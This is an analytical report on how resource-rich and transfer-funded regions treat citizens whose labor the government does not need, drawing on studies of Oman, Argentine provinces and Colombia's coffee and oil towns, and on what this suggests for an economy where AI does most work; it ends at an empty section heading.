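# How Resource-Rich Regions Treat Citizens Whose Labor the Government Does Not Need, and What That Suggests for an AI Economy

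## The question and the theory behind it

Most governments depend on taxes on wages, sales and business profits, so an official who wants a bigger budget has some reason to want residents who are healthy, educated and employed. That reason is weaker in places where the budget comes mainly from oil, gas, minerals or grants from a national treasury. A small workforce produces the income there, and most residents could stop working without reducing government revenue much. Political scientists have studied such places since about 1970, and much of their work now goes under the name "resource curse", meaning the harm that natural wealth can do to a country's economy, society or politics.

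The question behind that research is what makes a government care for people whose work it does not need. Since 2025 several writers on artificial intelligence have asked the same question about whole countries, because they expect machines to take over most of the work that governments now tax. Oil states are their main example of what might follow.

Theorists in this field mostly set aside the decency of some rulers and ask what a government would lose by neglecting people. The prospect of that loss gives people bargaining power, the ability to make a government spend on them or heed them. Residents have four main sources of it. They pay taxes and vote. They can cause disruption, which means stopping production by strike, blockade or sabotage. They also serve as the soldiers, police and clerks a government needs to carry out its orders.

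The leverage citizens get from taxes and service depends directly on their labor. People with no earnings pay little tax, and a government that can patrol its streets without police officers has no officers to keep content. Disruption depends on labor only in part. A strike works if the strikers' jobs matter, but villagers can block a pipeline road without having jobs. The right to vote does not formally depend on labor, but votes may lose their force once the other sources of leverage weaken, because someone has to deter the government from rigging or ignoring elections, and taxpayers, strikers and soldiers are the obvious candidates. Moving away (exit) also gives people leverage, but it hurts a government mainly through lost taxes and recruits, so it adds little where the government has little need of either.

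### Rents and what they do to politics

A rent here means government income that does not come from taxing residents' work or business. The clearest example is royalties, which are payments to government set as a share of the value of oil, gas or minerals extracted. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the modern idea of the "rentier state" to Hussein Mahdavy, who in 1970 described states that receive substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi added in 1987 that in such a state "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while everyone else distributes or spends it. Beblawi's point about labor helps explain why Ross does not count farm exporters as rentier states. Crops generally yield little rent, the money goes to private sellers, and growing them takes many workers. When Ross added farm exports to his statistical model alongside oil and minerals, he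 found no sign that they held democracy back.

A rentier region is a province, state or town whose government gets a large share of its revenue from rents. In this report, the payer can be foreign or domestic, including an oil company or the national treasury. A province with no oil wells therefore counts if the national government funds most of its budget.

Rents may change how a government treats people through three effects. One is the taxation effect, the claim that governments which tax little face weaker demands to account for themselves. It rests on a reading of early modern England and France in which subjects demanded representation because kings wanted their money. Ross reports similar patterns in the Middle East. Oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less answerable to the merchants who had once mattered to them, and in Jordan a fall in foreign aid and remittances brought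 louder calls for representation in the 1980s. However, John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxation in the region had produced revolts but no pressure for democracy.

The spending effect is the claim that governments use rents to buy support through jobs, subsidies or gifts. Much of this is patronage, the exchange of public jobs or favors for political support. Any ruler with money can do this, but oil provides a larger budget with fewer conditions attached. Scholars of Mexico have argued that the oil boom of the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule there. Ross also describes governments spending the same money to keep independent associations from forming.

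A further claim, the repression effect, is that rents pay for police and armed force used against opponents. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before the 1979 revolution, and in the 1990s the government of the Republic of Congo used an oil boom to train a special presidential guard. Ross gives a second reason why armies grow in resource-rich countries, which applies directly to regions. Minerals are concentrated in particular places, and if an ethnic or religious minority lives there, national and local politicians fight over who owns the revenue, and the central government may send troops.

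A government can do all of this in one budget, and it is difficult to measure how much each effect contributes. Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, measured against the size of the economy, went with a fall of 0.49 points over five years. He then added a measure of each mechanism in turn to see how much it reduced the oil effect. The share of revenue from taxes on people and companies reduced it by 17 percent, government consumption by 7 percent and military spending by 6 percent. These figures can't be added together because the samples differ. Other results fit the theory less well. The tax measure lost its statistical significance when Ross lagged it by two or three years instead of one, and adding the size of the armed forces, rather than military spending, made the oil effect slightly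 larger. Ross also reports in a footnote that oil lost its significance in a version of the model that compared each country only with itself over time.

Later work gives the central claim more support. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews newer studies in which the link between oil and autocracy survives that last comparison. He also reports that oil states were as likely as other states to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but that after 1979 the other states were almost three times as likely to do so. He attributes this change to the 1970s, when most oil-rich developing countries nationalized their petroleum industries and their rulers gained money that had been going to foreign companies. If he is right, the amount of oil a country has matters far less than the oil income its government collects. Critics respond that changes in a country's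 oil income do not predict changes in its democracy score. Ross accepts this for short-run changes but maintains that the long-run level of oil income still matters.

### Welfare or neglect

Democracy scores are a crude measure of how a government treats people, because someone living under an autocrat can still have access to a good clinic. Theories about clinics and schools in resource-rich states contradict one another, as Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out in *From Rents to Welfare*. One tradition, based mainly on Middle Eastern cases, predicts that rulers with oil will provide large-scale welfare to keep the peace. The other, based mainly on formal models, predicts that a small elite will keep the rents and leave everyone else in misery, since the elite does not need a working domestic economy to get rich.

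Some resource-rich states have greatly improved their citizens' lives, while others have done much less. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents slightly above 8,000 dollars per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, compared with a Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years and stayed above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

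The comparison is imperfect. The mortality figures begin in 1971 but the rent figures begin only in 1995, so the rent figures do not show what each ruler had to spend in the early years. One mortality series also covers children, while Equatorial Guinea's covers infants. If those labels are exact, the comparison makes Equatorial Guinea look better than it should, because infant deaths are only a part of child deaths. Still, the gap between 9 and 109 is far too wide for differences of definition to explain.

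A made-up example shows how the same kind of money can lead to both results. Suppose a government spends 100 on a school that raises taxable output by 300. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the treasury gets back 120, a gain of 20, so even a ruler who cared about nobody would build the school. If the school raises taxable output by only 100, the treasury gets back 40, and the ruler will build it only if votes or threats make it worth at least another 60 to him.

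Put generally, a self-interested government spends when

*t* × *g* + *p* ≥ *c*

where *c* is the cost, *g* the gain in taxable output, *t* the tax rate, and *p* whatever the spending is worth politically. At a cost of 100 and a rate of 40 percent the break-even gain is 250. Above that the school pays for itself, and below it politics has to cover the shortfall.

Oil may leave *g* unchanged. The pupils could still grow up to be productive, but a government with oil money may not bother to tax them much. At a tax rate of 10 percent, a gain of 300 brings in 30, so the political term must supply the other 70. The second half of the case for neglect is that the political term can be negative, because schooled and healthy people make more capable opponents. If a ruler would pay 20 to avoid the trouble he expects from the school, then in the example where the treasury gets back 40, he is 80 short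 instead of 60.

Rents weaken the economic reason to spend, but they also make spending easier. A government with plenty of oil money can lose 60 on a school without raising taxes or cutting the army, which a poor government cannot do. Eibl and Hertog argue that political incentives determine which effect prevails. They expect oil-rich rulers to enrich themselves and provide little unless an organized mass movement wants to take over the central government. Rulers then have a strong reason to buy people off and the money to do it.

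Their main example is Oman's own history, a good one because the country tried both policies within a few years. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, held on to the money. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". A leftist insurgency had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 it aimed to liberate the whole country, and by 1970 a second movement was organizing in the north. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Total spending had more than doubled by 1971. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil was already flowing before the coup, but the threat to the government had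 since grown and the country had a new ruler.

That last point is also a weakness, since a coup, a family quarrel and pressure from determined British advisers all came at once. So Eibl and Hertog also ran a worldwide test. They compared each oil-rich country that faced a mass movement against its central government with a weighted average of countries that did not, choosing the weights to match the country's record before the threat. Over the 15 years after the threat appeared, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and access to health care became more equal. Access to education also became more equal, though that result was less robust. Separatist movements brought no consistent gain, and neither did threats to the central government in countries without oil. Repression rose after every kind of threat, so welfare did not replace it.

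Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that movements do not arise at random. They find the effect for leftist movements, which are most of their cases, but not for religious or fascist ones. The formal models predict that oil-rich rulers who face no threat treat people worse than rulers without oil do, but Eibl and Hertog's method cannot show whether this is true. Their result on separatists is discouraging for resource-rich regions. People in an oil province are more likely to threaten to leave or to shut off the oil than to seize the capital, and on this evidence a threat to leave does not reliably get them schools.

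### The argument about AI

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply the neglect prediction to AI. They believe rulers now put up with citizens' demands because they "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". If companies build artificial general intelligence, AI that does most economically valuable work better than people can, they expect income to come from land, capital, energy and control over AI. States and firms would then lose their financial reason to invest in ordinary people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse. In the arithmetic above, *g* would fall toward zero because employers would no longer want what schools teach, and no tax rate would restore it.

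They think incentives shape societies in the long run but don't settle everything, because culture and institutions change slowly. Norway, they think, escaped the resource curse because it was already a stable, well-run democracy when it found oil. They support the long-run claim with an example from long before oil. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron could arm a whole infantry, and power and wealth spread out.

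They also respond to the Omani case, arguing that a regime that buys people off under threat still has no economic reason to look after them and can go back to force later. They add that a government with advanced AI could spot almost any threat early, and that cheap autonomous drones might make an armed uprising hopeless. That would push *p* down along with *g*. Eibl and Hertog give some reason to doubt, at least for oil, that a government stops providing once the threat fades. Oman's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, and the government went on providing.

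In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument. They write that people keep a state in line with their interests explicitly, through means such as voting, and implicitly, because the state needs them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. They suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent. They argue that AI weakens this influence in several ways at once. Tax revenue comes from AI profits. Machines do much of the policing and fighting, which removes officers who might refuse an order and makes protest easier to predict and shut down. AI systems draft and interpret laws that citizens find increasingly hard to follow.

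Citizens could lose political power without a coup or a rogue AI. Elections may continue, and services may even improve for a time. But a state that lives on taxes from AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation", and it would have less to lose than before by rolling back their rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution solves the problem. If the government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people will have money to live on, but they will depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

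The premise that labor will lose its place in the economy is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues described the American labor share as remarkably stable, at around 60 percent of output for over a century. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, reported it at a record low, though she wrote that the fall predated the AI boom. More broadly, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

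People who write about AI often use only part of the evidence from oil states. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes), connects the disempowerment argument to rentier states and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman is a strange example of that, since it brought child mortality down to 9 per thousand. It is instead a hard case for the argument, because its government did not need its people's labor but schooled them anyway once it was frightened enough.

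### Why regions make a useful test

Comparisons between countries cannot settle much of this. Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ in religion, colonial history, neighbors, language and ruler, and any of these might explain the difference in their clinics. Two provinces of one country share a constitution, a currency, national laws and usually much of their culture, so if only one has oil, a researcher has fewer other differences to account for. World oil prices, which no governor controls, raise or lower the oil province's income from year to year but have little effect on its neighbor's budget. Because local people did not cause these windfalls, later changes in schools, payrolls, theft or elections are easier to attribute to the money.

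Ross sees the move to regional research as promising because the data are often better and the case for cause and effect is more convincing. He counts seven studies, from Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, all showing that windfalls kept elected local officials in office longer. He does not take this as proof of harm, because voters may be rewarding good services or politicians may be buying votes. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the money bought.

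He also warns that regional data do not suit some questions. They can hardly show whether rents keep a dictatorship alive, because a province does not choose its country's regime and usually does not command an army. Its people also have a national backstop, meaning the courts, elections, transfers and rights that the national state supplies whatever the regional government does. They may therefore fare better than the people of an independent state with the same budget.

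## Argentina's provinces: oil, federal transfers and public payrolls

Argentina's provinces spend much more than they collect in taxes. The 23 provinces and the self-governing capital city, which researchers usually count as a 24th, run the schools, the public hospitals, the police and most of the courts, and they employ about two thirds of the country's public workers. The national government collects the big taxes on sales and incomes and passes part of the proceeds down through a scheme called *coparticipación*. The political scientist Carlos Gervasoni (2023), in *Cuatro décadas de federalismo y democracia*, estimates that the province of Buenos Aires covers about half of its spending with its own taxes, while Catamarca, Formosa, La Rioja and Santiago del Estero cover less than a tenth.

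Argentina's poorer provinces do not get larger federal transfers per resident. In the late 1980s the president and the governors negotiated a fixed percentage for each province and gave no clear reason for the numbers. In *Federalismo regresivo*, Gervasoni found that population size accounts for almost three quarters of the variation in transfers per resident, with smaller provinces getting more, and that poverty has practically no correlation with it. In 2022 the treasury sent Buenos Aires 113,000 pesos per resident and sent six small provinces, including poor Formosa and prosperous Tierra del Fuego, between 397,000 and 534,000 per resident each. Provinces with oil or gas also keep all their royalties.

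La Rioja is therefore a rentier region with hardly any oil. It receives federal money by law whether or not its residents have jobs, so a president cannot simply withhold it. Local growth does not bring in much more, because the big taxes on new business go into the national pool and the province's percentage of the pool stays the same. In the school example, *t* is therefore low for every provincial government in Argentina. The provinces differ mainly in how much money they have to spend regardless of local growth.

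The odd formula helps researchers because a governor cannot raise the province's percentage by treating people well or badly. But it does not rule out that a family or party may find it easier to dominate 300,000 people than 14 million, with or without transfers.

### Rents without oil

In *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (2010), Gervasoni argues that any large, regular income a government can spend without taxing anyone weakens democracy, whether it comes from oil or from transfers. He puts more weight on the effect of the spending than on the effect of low taxation. In an interview published as Gervasoni and Carvalho's *Democracia e autoritarismo em níveis local e nacional* (2025), he says that in places like Formosa most workers have a provincial job or depend on a provincial program. Local media depend on government advertising, and many of the few local firms depend on government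 contracts. As a result, hardly anyone can oppose the governor without risking their income.

Nelson Rojas de Carvalho, who interviewed Gervasoni, objected that most Brazilian towns also live on transfers, yet their elections are fiercely competitive. Gervasoni replied that dependence on transfers matters less than their size. A town hall's budget is usually small relative to the town's economy, so most voters earn their living elsewhere, whereas a rentier province's budget is most of its economy.

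To test the theory, Gervasoni built two democracy scores for each province. The first uses the public record for every governor's term since 1983, when military rule ended. It combines the ruling party's share of the vote for governor, its shares of legislative votes and seats, whether power has changed hands, and the rules on re-election. Anyone can recompute it, but it measures how dominant the ruling party is. Gervasoni admits that treating this as a measure of democracy takes a "leap of inference", since Sweden's Social Democrats and Japan's Liberal Democrats also won for decades in democracies. He answers that those parties ran countries that were doing very well, whereas Formosa and La Rioja are poor and badly governed.

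For the other score, Gervasoni (2011), in *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Democracy*, surveyed 155 experts, 3 to 12 per province, about the period from 2003 to 2007. He asked about topics such as electoral fraud, punishment of critical journalists and police action against opponents, and derived 17 indices from the answers. This score comes closer to what most people mean by democracy, but experts on the same province sometimes disagreed. The two scores correlate, though not very strongly.

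Gervasoni found that provinces with large transfers and little local taxation were less democratic. The result held when he allowed for economic development, changed the statistical method or used different measures. It also explained the differences between provinces better than the usual rival theory, that democracy is weaker in poorer and more traditional places. The survey results in *Democracy, Authoritarianism, and Hybrid Regimes in the Argentine Provinces* (2010) show that almost everyone could vote and stand for office, and that no province was a plain dictatorship. Democracy was weakest in the checks that legislatures and courts placed on governors. He calls the worst cases hybrid regimes, because they hold real elections in which incumbents have given themselves an unfair advantage.

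This evidence may not show cause and effect. The percentages have barely changed since the 1980s, so transfers differ much more between provinces than within one province over time. The test therefore relies heavily on comparing the same two dozen places, which differ in other lasting ways. Michael Buehler, reviewing Gervasoni's later book, complains that the theory is static and does not explain why Tierra del Fuego, which receives some of the largest transfers, became more democratic over time. Buehler also argues, much as Drago and Laine do about Norway, that rents may do less harm where a capable state existed before the rents did.

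### Formosa

Formosa, a northern province of roughly half a million people, is Gervasoni's standard example. He estimates that about 60 percent of its people work for the state. Provincial government spending averaged 53 percent of the province's output between 1988 and 2003, against 13 percent in Mendoza and 6 percent in Buenos Aires. The Peronist party has governed Formosa since 1983. By 2025 Gildo Insfrán had been governor for 30 years, and he regularly won with more than 70 percent of the vote.

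Residents do benefit from this arrangement. Provincial jobs are secure, though low-paid, and Gervasoni grants that transfers let such provinces maintain reasonable social standards that their own production could not pay for. But in the 2001 census, 28 percent of Formosa's households had unmet basic needs, such as a decent house or a toilet, the highest figure in the country. Misiones, another poor northeastern province, had a lower figure, 23.5 percent, even though it receives relatively little under the transfer formula. Formosa may have started out poorer, however, and one census cannot show what it would have been like with less money.

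Gervasoni thinks Insfrán has good reason to leave things as they are. If Formosa had a thriving private economy, more voters would earn their living outside the government and more newspapers could afford to criticize it. This is the negative political term from the school example. Private firms also have to compete for workers with a government that offers steady jobs for little work. Gervasoni cites Mendoza as evidence against blaming geography, since it built a wine industry and tourism in a desert while receiving one of the worst deals from the transfer system.

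The incentive argument is plausible, but he supports it by comparing pairs of provinces and does not measure the effect of transfers on growth. Mendoza's government faces the same low *t* as Formosa's, so something besides tax incentives must have started its wine industry.

During the pandemic in 2020, Formosa closed its borders even to its own residents, and about 6,000 of them could not go home. The provincial government forced people returning from travel into state-run centers. Argentina's national institutions set some limits on provincial governments. The Supreme Court stopped the governors of Santiago del Estero in 2013 and La Rioja in 2019 from running again when their provincial constitutions did not allow it. National governments have also taken over provinces six times since 1983, but according to Gervasoni they mostly did so after popular uprisings or notorious crimes linked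 to people in power. These limits have protected residents from scandalous abuses far more than from decades of one-party rule.

### What the oil money bought

Formosa's case suggests that governments spend rents on public payrolls. Argentina's oil provinces receive royalties as well as transfers, so researchers can check whether governments treat the two alike. *How Do Subnational Governments React to Shocks to Different Revenue Sources* (Besfamille, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) does this for 1988 to 2003. To find changes in revenue that governors could not have caused, it combines each province's fixed percentage of the national transfer pool with yearly changes in that pool, and each province's earlier oil wealth with changes in the world oil price.

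Provinces spent 76 centavos of each extra peso of transfers on public consumption, meaning the running costs of government, and used 22 to reduce debt. The eight provinces with substantial oil or gas treated extra transfers in much the same way, but they put 95 centavos of each extra peso of royalties toward debt. Besfamille and colleagues found that these provinces saved more as their reserves ran down, and found no sign that the greater volatility of royalties explained the saving. The governments seem to have treated royalties as money that would end, and to have been more willing to spend transfers on payroll because transfers looked permanent.

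In *Oil Rents and Patronage* (2018), the political scientist Lucas González looked at a longer period, 1983 to 2013, and asked when oil money goes to salaries. He thinks it depends on whether the oil industry is hiring. When it is, it pays better than the government, so fewer people want public jobs. It also draws newcomers who need roads, schools and housing, and the government spends its rents on those. When the industry lays people off, they turn to the government, and a governor facing protests puts them on the payroll. González also expects public jobs to grow where rents rise but the industry does not hire, because nothing draws workers away from them.

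He illustrates this with two provinces. Neuquén depended on oil, and a single local party, the Movimiento Popular Neuquino, had won every democratic provincial election since 1962. Mendoza had a varied economy and a ban on re-electing governors, and its governing party changed regularly.

| | Neuquén | Mendoza |
|---|---|---|
| Oil rents, share of budget | 23.2% (1995), 64.5% (2002) | 4.0% (1995), 21.6% (2002) |
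| Oil and mining, share of jobs | 15% (2014) | 2.3% (1996), 1.8% (2014) |
| Public works, share of budget | 8.1% (2000), 19.2% (2003), 8.9% (2012) | 8.7% (1997), 4.8% (2002) |
| Personnel, share of budget | 51.3% (2001), 34.5% (2006), 50.4% (2012) | 45.2% (2005), 50.3% (2009) |

In Neuquén, public works grew from 8.1 to 19.2 percent of the budget in three years, a rise of 137 percent, not the 237 percent González reports. The share spent on personnel fell 17 points, then rose 16 after the oil industry slowed. During the boom, the province had trouble keeping doctors, nurses, police officers and accountants because oil companies paid more. The new money also fell well short of what the newcomers needed. The town of Añelo grew from 1,742 people in 2001 to about 6,000 in 2015 and still had no hospital.

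Mendoza's oil rents grew by 18 percentage points of the budget, but its oil and mining industry employed only 4,300 people in 2009, up from 4,000 in 2006. Public works shrank, while the number of public employees rose 35 percent, from 67,600 in 2006 to 91,600 in 2014. Mendoza is the closer parallel to the future Drago and Laine describe, in which income rises and employers do not need more people. Its government hired residents rather than abandoning them. It did this under competitive elections, so governors do not need a captive electorate to spend rents on jobs.

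Both stories are more complicated than González suggests. He treats all personnel spending as patronage, so a nurse's salary counts the same as a party loyalist's. Personnel spending can also fall as a share of the budget without any loss of jobs. If the total budget had grown by about half, a wage bill that stayed constant in pesos would have dropped from 51 to 34.5 percent of it. In Neuquén, the number of employees in social services, including health and education, rose 40 percent at the height of the boom, from 22,820 in 1999 to 32,039 in 2007. The oil money changed the balance between building and hiring, but residents got more of both.

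The dates also make it hard to isolate the effect of oil. Neuquén's starting point is 2001, when Argentina was sliding into a financial crisis so severe that some provinces issued their own money. Mendoza's rents had jumped by 2002, but its public workforce grew between 2006 and 2014, when, as Gervasoni notes, the whole Argentine public sector expanded enormously. Some of Mendoza's hiring, and some of Neuquén's return to a heavy payroll, would probably have happened without oil.

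González's statistical test covers more provinces. It uses 202 yearly observations from 17 of them and lets the effect of rents vary with the share of jobs in oil and mining. If *E* is that share in percent, and the main term is the product of two logarithms, his coefficients give the percentage change in the payroll's budget share for each 1 percent rise in rents:

0.016 − 0.022 × ln(*E*)

At 15 percent, Neuquén's level in 2014, this comes to about −0.044. If rents tripled there, the payroll's share of the budget would fall by about 5 percent, for example from 48 percent to 46. The matching equation for public works implies that their share would rise by about 17 percent, or roughly from 19 percent to 22. At 2 percent, close to Mendoza's level, the effect on the payroll is almost zero.

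These effects are real but modest. Neuquén's payroll share fell by 17 points while its rents nearly tripled, and the equation accounts for about 2 of those points. The equation also offers little support for the idea that oil money without oil jobs increases the payroll, for which the evidence comes mostly from Mendoza.

The model has other limits. It explains 26 percent of the variation in payroll shares and 20 percent in public works shares. It measures how many people work in oil and mining, but the theory is about whether the industry is hiring or firing. González controlled for regions such as Patagonia but not for individual provinces, because he had only about 12 years of data for each. Lasting differences between neighboring provinces can therefore look like effects of oil. And because payroll and public works are shares of one budget, a rise in one tends to push down the other whatever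 the governor intends.

The evidence on unrest supports González's conclusion that public hiring in Neuquén worked as insurance for people who had lost private-sector jobs. In 2009, as the oil industry contracted, Neuquén had 316 protests, more than any other province, and a strike every two days on average. Mendoza saw nothing comparable, because shops, services and factories took in many of those who lost oil jobs. If González is right, the bargaining power of Neuquén's laid-off workers came from protests and votes, not from the taxes they paid. But they had recently worked in a large industry with unions and a habit of protest, and people who have never had such jobs may find it harder to organize.

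### Mayors as rivals

Public jobs make residents depend on whoever controls the budget, so it matters how many officials have budgets of their own. Some Argentine provinces pass a large part of their rents on to town governments, while others keep nearly everything for the governor. Díaz-Rioseco's *Blessing and Curse* compares these provinces and finds that oil reduced political competition only in those that shared little or nothing with their towns. Where mayors received a substantial share, governors had less to spend, and mayors could provide services and jobs without the governor's favor.

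*Fiscal Origins of Subnational Democracy* (2022) extends this to federal transfers and offers an answer to Buehler's puzzle about Tierra del Fuego. Tierra del Fuego and Santa Cruz receive the largest transfers in the country, but Santa Cruz's governor kept control of the money, while Tierra del Fuego gave more of it to its towns. Across the provinces, the ruling party's advantage from transfers shrank as the towns' share grew, and eventually disappeared. If this is right, a government can live on rents without becoming a one-party regime, as long as several elected officials control the money and compete for support.

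Sharing royalties with towns may also affect what residents receive. In *The Impact of Oil Rents on Subnational Development*, González and Lodola compared Neuquén, which gives towns 15 percent of its royalties, with Santa Cruz, which gives them very little. On the human development index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, Neuquén averaged 0.77 between 1996 and 2010 and Santa Cruz 0.68. Santa Cruz did slightly better on literacy and school enrollment, so its lower score reflects income and life expectancy. They also compared provinces before and after the oil boom of 1999 to 2003. Industry's share of output grew by 7.9 percentage points more in provinces that shared generously and had oil close to their cities than in provinces with neither feature, but the human development index showed no clear difference.

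González and Lodola offer a further reason why Santa Cruz's residents might get less. Its main oil towns are about 750 kilometers from the provincial capital, the workforce there is small and often temporary, and a protest in an empty stretch of Patagonia attracts little attention. In Neuquén, the main oil area is about 100 kilometers from the largest city. They did not measure protest, so they could not test this explanation, though it fits Neuquén's record of constant strikes.

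Neuquén does not fit the argument about mayors well, because it shared its royalties and yet the same party governed it for six decades. That party lost the governorship in 2023 to Rolando Figueroa, a former vice governor from its own ranks. Ruling parties in Santa Cruz and San Luis lost the same year. Long one-party rule therefore ended both in a province that shared its rents and in one that did not, at a time when very high inflation and poverty made incumbents across the country vulnerable.

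A change of party may not change much. Gervasoni recalls that in Santiago del Estero, which a married couple had dominated for years, Gerardo Zamora, the opposition mayor of the provincial capital, won the governorship in 2005. Federal transfers continued throughout, and Zamora and his wife built a political dynasty that Gervasoni considers at least as domineering as the old one.

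## Colombia: coffee towns, oil towns and local taxes

Colombia has about 1,100 municipalities, which gives researchers far more to compare than Argentina's two dozen provinces, where a single unusual governor can sway a statistical result. Since the early 1990s, the municipalities' elected mayors have shared responsibility for schools, clinics and drinking water with the governments of the country's 32 departments. Hundreds of the municipalities grow coffee, and a few dozen produce oil. A higher coffee price makes local labor more valuable, while a higher oil price raises the local government's revenue but leaves most workers' wages unchanged.

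### Coffee, oil and the civil war

Colombia's civil war grew out of a communist insurgency in the 1960s. By the late 1990s two guerrilla armies, the FARC and the ELN, were fighting the government and right-wing paramilitary groups. Landowners and drug traffickers had founded the paramilitaries in the 1980s to resist guerrilla extortion. The guerrillas and the paramilitaries both recruited rural workers and funded themselves partly through cocaine, kidnapping and stolen public money.

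Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, treat joining an armed group as a choice between jobs. Suppose a coffee picker earns 100 a month and a paramilitary commander offers 90. The picker stays on the farm. If the coffee price collapses and the farm wage drops to 70, the commander can recruit pickers without raising his offer. Dube and Vargas call this the opportunity-cost channel, after the economists' term for what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. When farm wages rise, a recruit gives up more by fighting, so violence should fall.

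Higher prices also leave more to steal. If a town's oil revenue rises from 50 to 200 while wages stay at 100, a commander has more reason to fight for the town and can afford more men. Dube and Vargas call this the rapacity channel. A price rise can increase both wages and loot, and its effect on fighting depends on which grows faster.

Colombian coffee tends to grow on terraced slopes where workers have to pick it by hand. In 1997 it provided 30 percent of rural jobs, so workers receive much of the gain when coffee prices rise. Oil needs few workers, but producing towns received royalties in proportion to their output, and armed groups went after that money. In one town, paramilitaries forced officials to award contracts to certain firms and then took 30 percent of the money from those firms. Elsewhere, armed groups kidnapped and killed mayors. They also stole oil, drilling so many holes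 in the main pipeline that it was nicknamed "the flute".

To test the theory, Dube and Vargas used a database of more than 21,000 war-related events between 1988 and 2005. Its compilers drew on 25 newspapers and on reports from Catholic priests in places journalists seldom visited. Across 978 municipalities, Dube and Vargas checked whether violence changed more in the places that produced more coffee or oil when the price of that commodity moved. Colombia sold less than 1 percent of the world's oil exports, so events there could not plausibly move the oil price. But it was the world's second-largest coffee exporter for most of the period, so fighting there might itself have raised the coffee price. For coffee, Dube and Vargas therefore relied on price movements that followed from exports by Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. Coffee prices soared after frost ruined Brazil's crop in 1994, then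 fell after 1997 because of new planting in Brazil and Vietnam.

The table gives their estimates of extra yearly violence in the average producing town, compared with towns that did not produce the commodity.

| | Coffee price halves, 1997–2003 | Oil price nearly quadruples, 1998–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla attacks | +18% | no significant change |
| Paramilitary attacks | +31% | +14% |
| Armed clashes | +22% | no significant change |
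| War-related deaths | +14% | no significant change |

Dube and Vargas describe the price changes as a 68 percent fall and a 137 percent rise. Those figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 49 percent and a rise of about 290 percent.

They estimate that the coffee slump caused 1,013 additional deaths over seven years, which is probably too low. They appear to have divided the full effect of the price fall by seven, although their model already measures events per year. Without that division, the same coefficients imply that a typical coffee town had about 0.63 more guerrilla attacks a year at 2003 prices than at 1997 prices, compared with an average of 0.49 for all towns over the whole period. But their coffee estimates were much smaller in a 2009 draft, mostly between 4 and 9 percent. The estimates probably grew partly because they later predicted each town's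 coffee land from its rainfall and temperature instead of using the area planted in 1997, a year of very high prices. The estimates also grew when they tried this in the draft. The direction of the coffee effect is much more certain than its size.

The evidence on wages fits the opportunity-cost channel. The coffee slump cut rural wages in the average coffee town by roughly a third and hours worked by roughly a quarter, compared with towns that grew no coffee. The oil price had no significant effect on either. The oil boom increased the budget line that includes royalties by about 5 percent in the average oil town. It also led paramilitaries to kidnap more politicians and community leaders.

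The evidence on oil is weaker. Only 39 municipalities in the sample produced oil, and 12 of them produced 90 percent of the output. A 5 percent rise in one budget line also seems a small incentive for a big increase in attacks, though armed groups could steal oil as well as royalties. Dube and Vargas had no direct data on recruitment or stolen budgets, and they acknowledge that their evidence for both channels is indirect.

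The pattern extends beyond coffee and oil to six other exports. When the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco fell, violence generally rose in the towns that grew them. When the prices of coal and gold rose, guerrillas attacked more often in the towns that mined them. The evidence on the crops is only a correlation, because the data on where farmers grew them come from 2005, the last year of the study, and the war may have affected what people planted.

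Dube and Vargas also checked other explanations for the violence. When coffee prices fell, planting of coca, the raw material of cocaine, did not rise significantly more in coffee towns, so a switch to coca probably does not explain the violence there. Paramilitary massacres of civilians rose along with the oil price, which does not fit the explanation that oil towns hired paramilitaries for protection. Nelson (2023), using two sources of conflict data, found no support for the idea that grievances explain the link between farm incomes and rebel violence in Colombia.

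The study measures armed conflict, so it is only indirect evidence of how governments treat citizens. Its most relevant measure is the number of attacks by the Colombian military, which rose in coffee towns when the coffee price fell. Dube and Vargas interpret this as the army fighting harder where armed groups had become more active. The slump therefore brought more guerrillas, paramilitaries and soldiers to coffee towns, but the research did not measure whether it also reduced the number of teachers or made clinics worse.

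The coffee result shows that people become cheaper for armed groups to recruit when their work loses its value, not that they gain leverage. In Eibl and Hertog's cases, movements that threatened to take over the central government often pushed oil-rich rulers to spend on welfare. Colombia's guerrillas also wanted to overthrow the government and claimed to speak for the rural poor, but Dube and Vargas note that observers widely regarded them as motivated by money. Many of the people who suffered from the extra violence were themselves poor and rural.

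### The same mayor with two kinds of money

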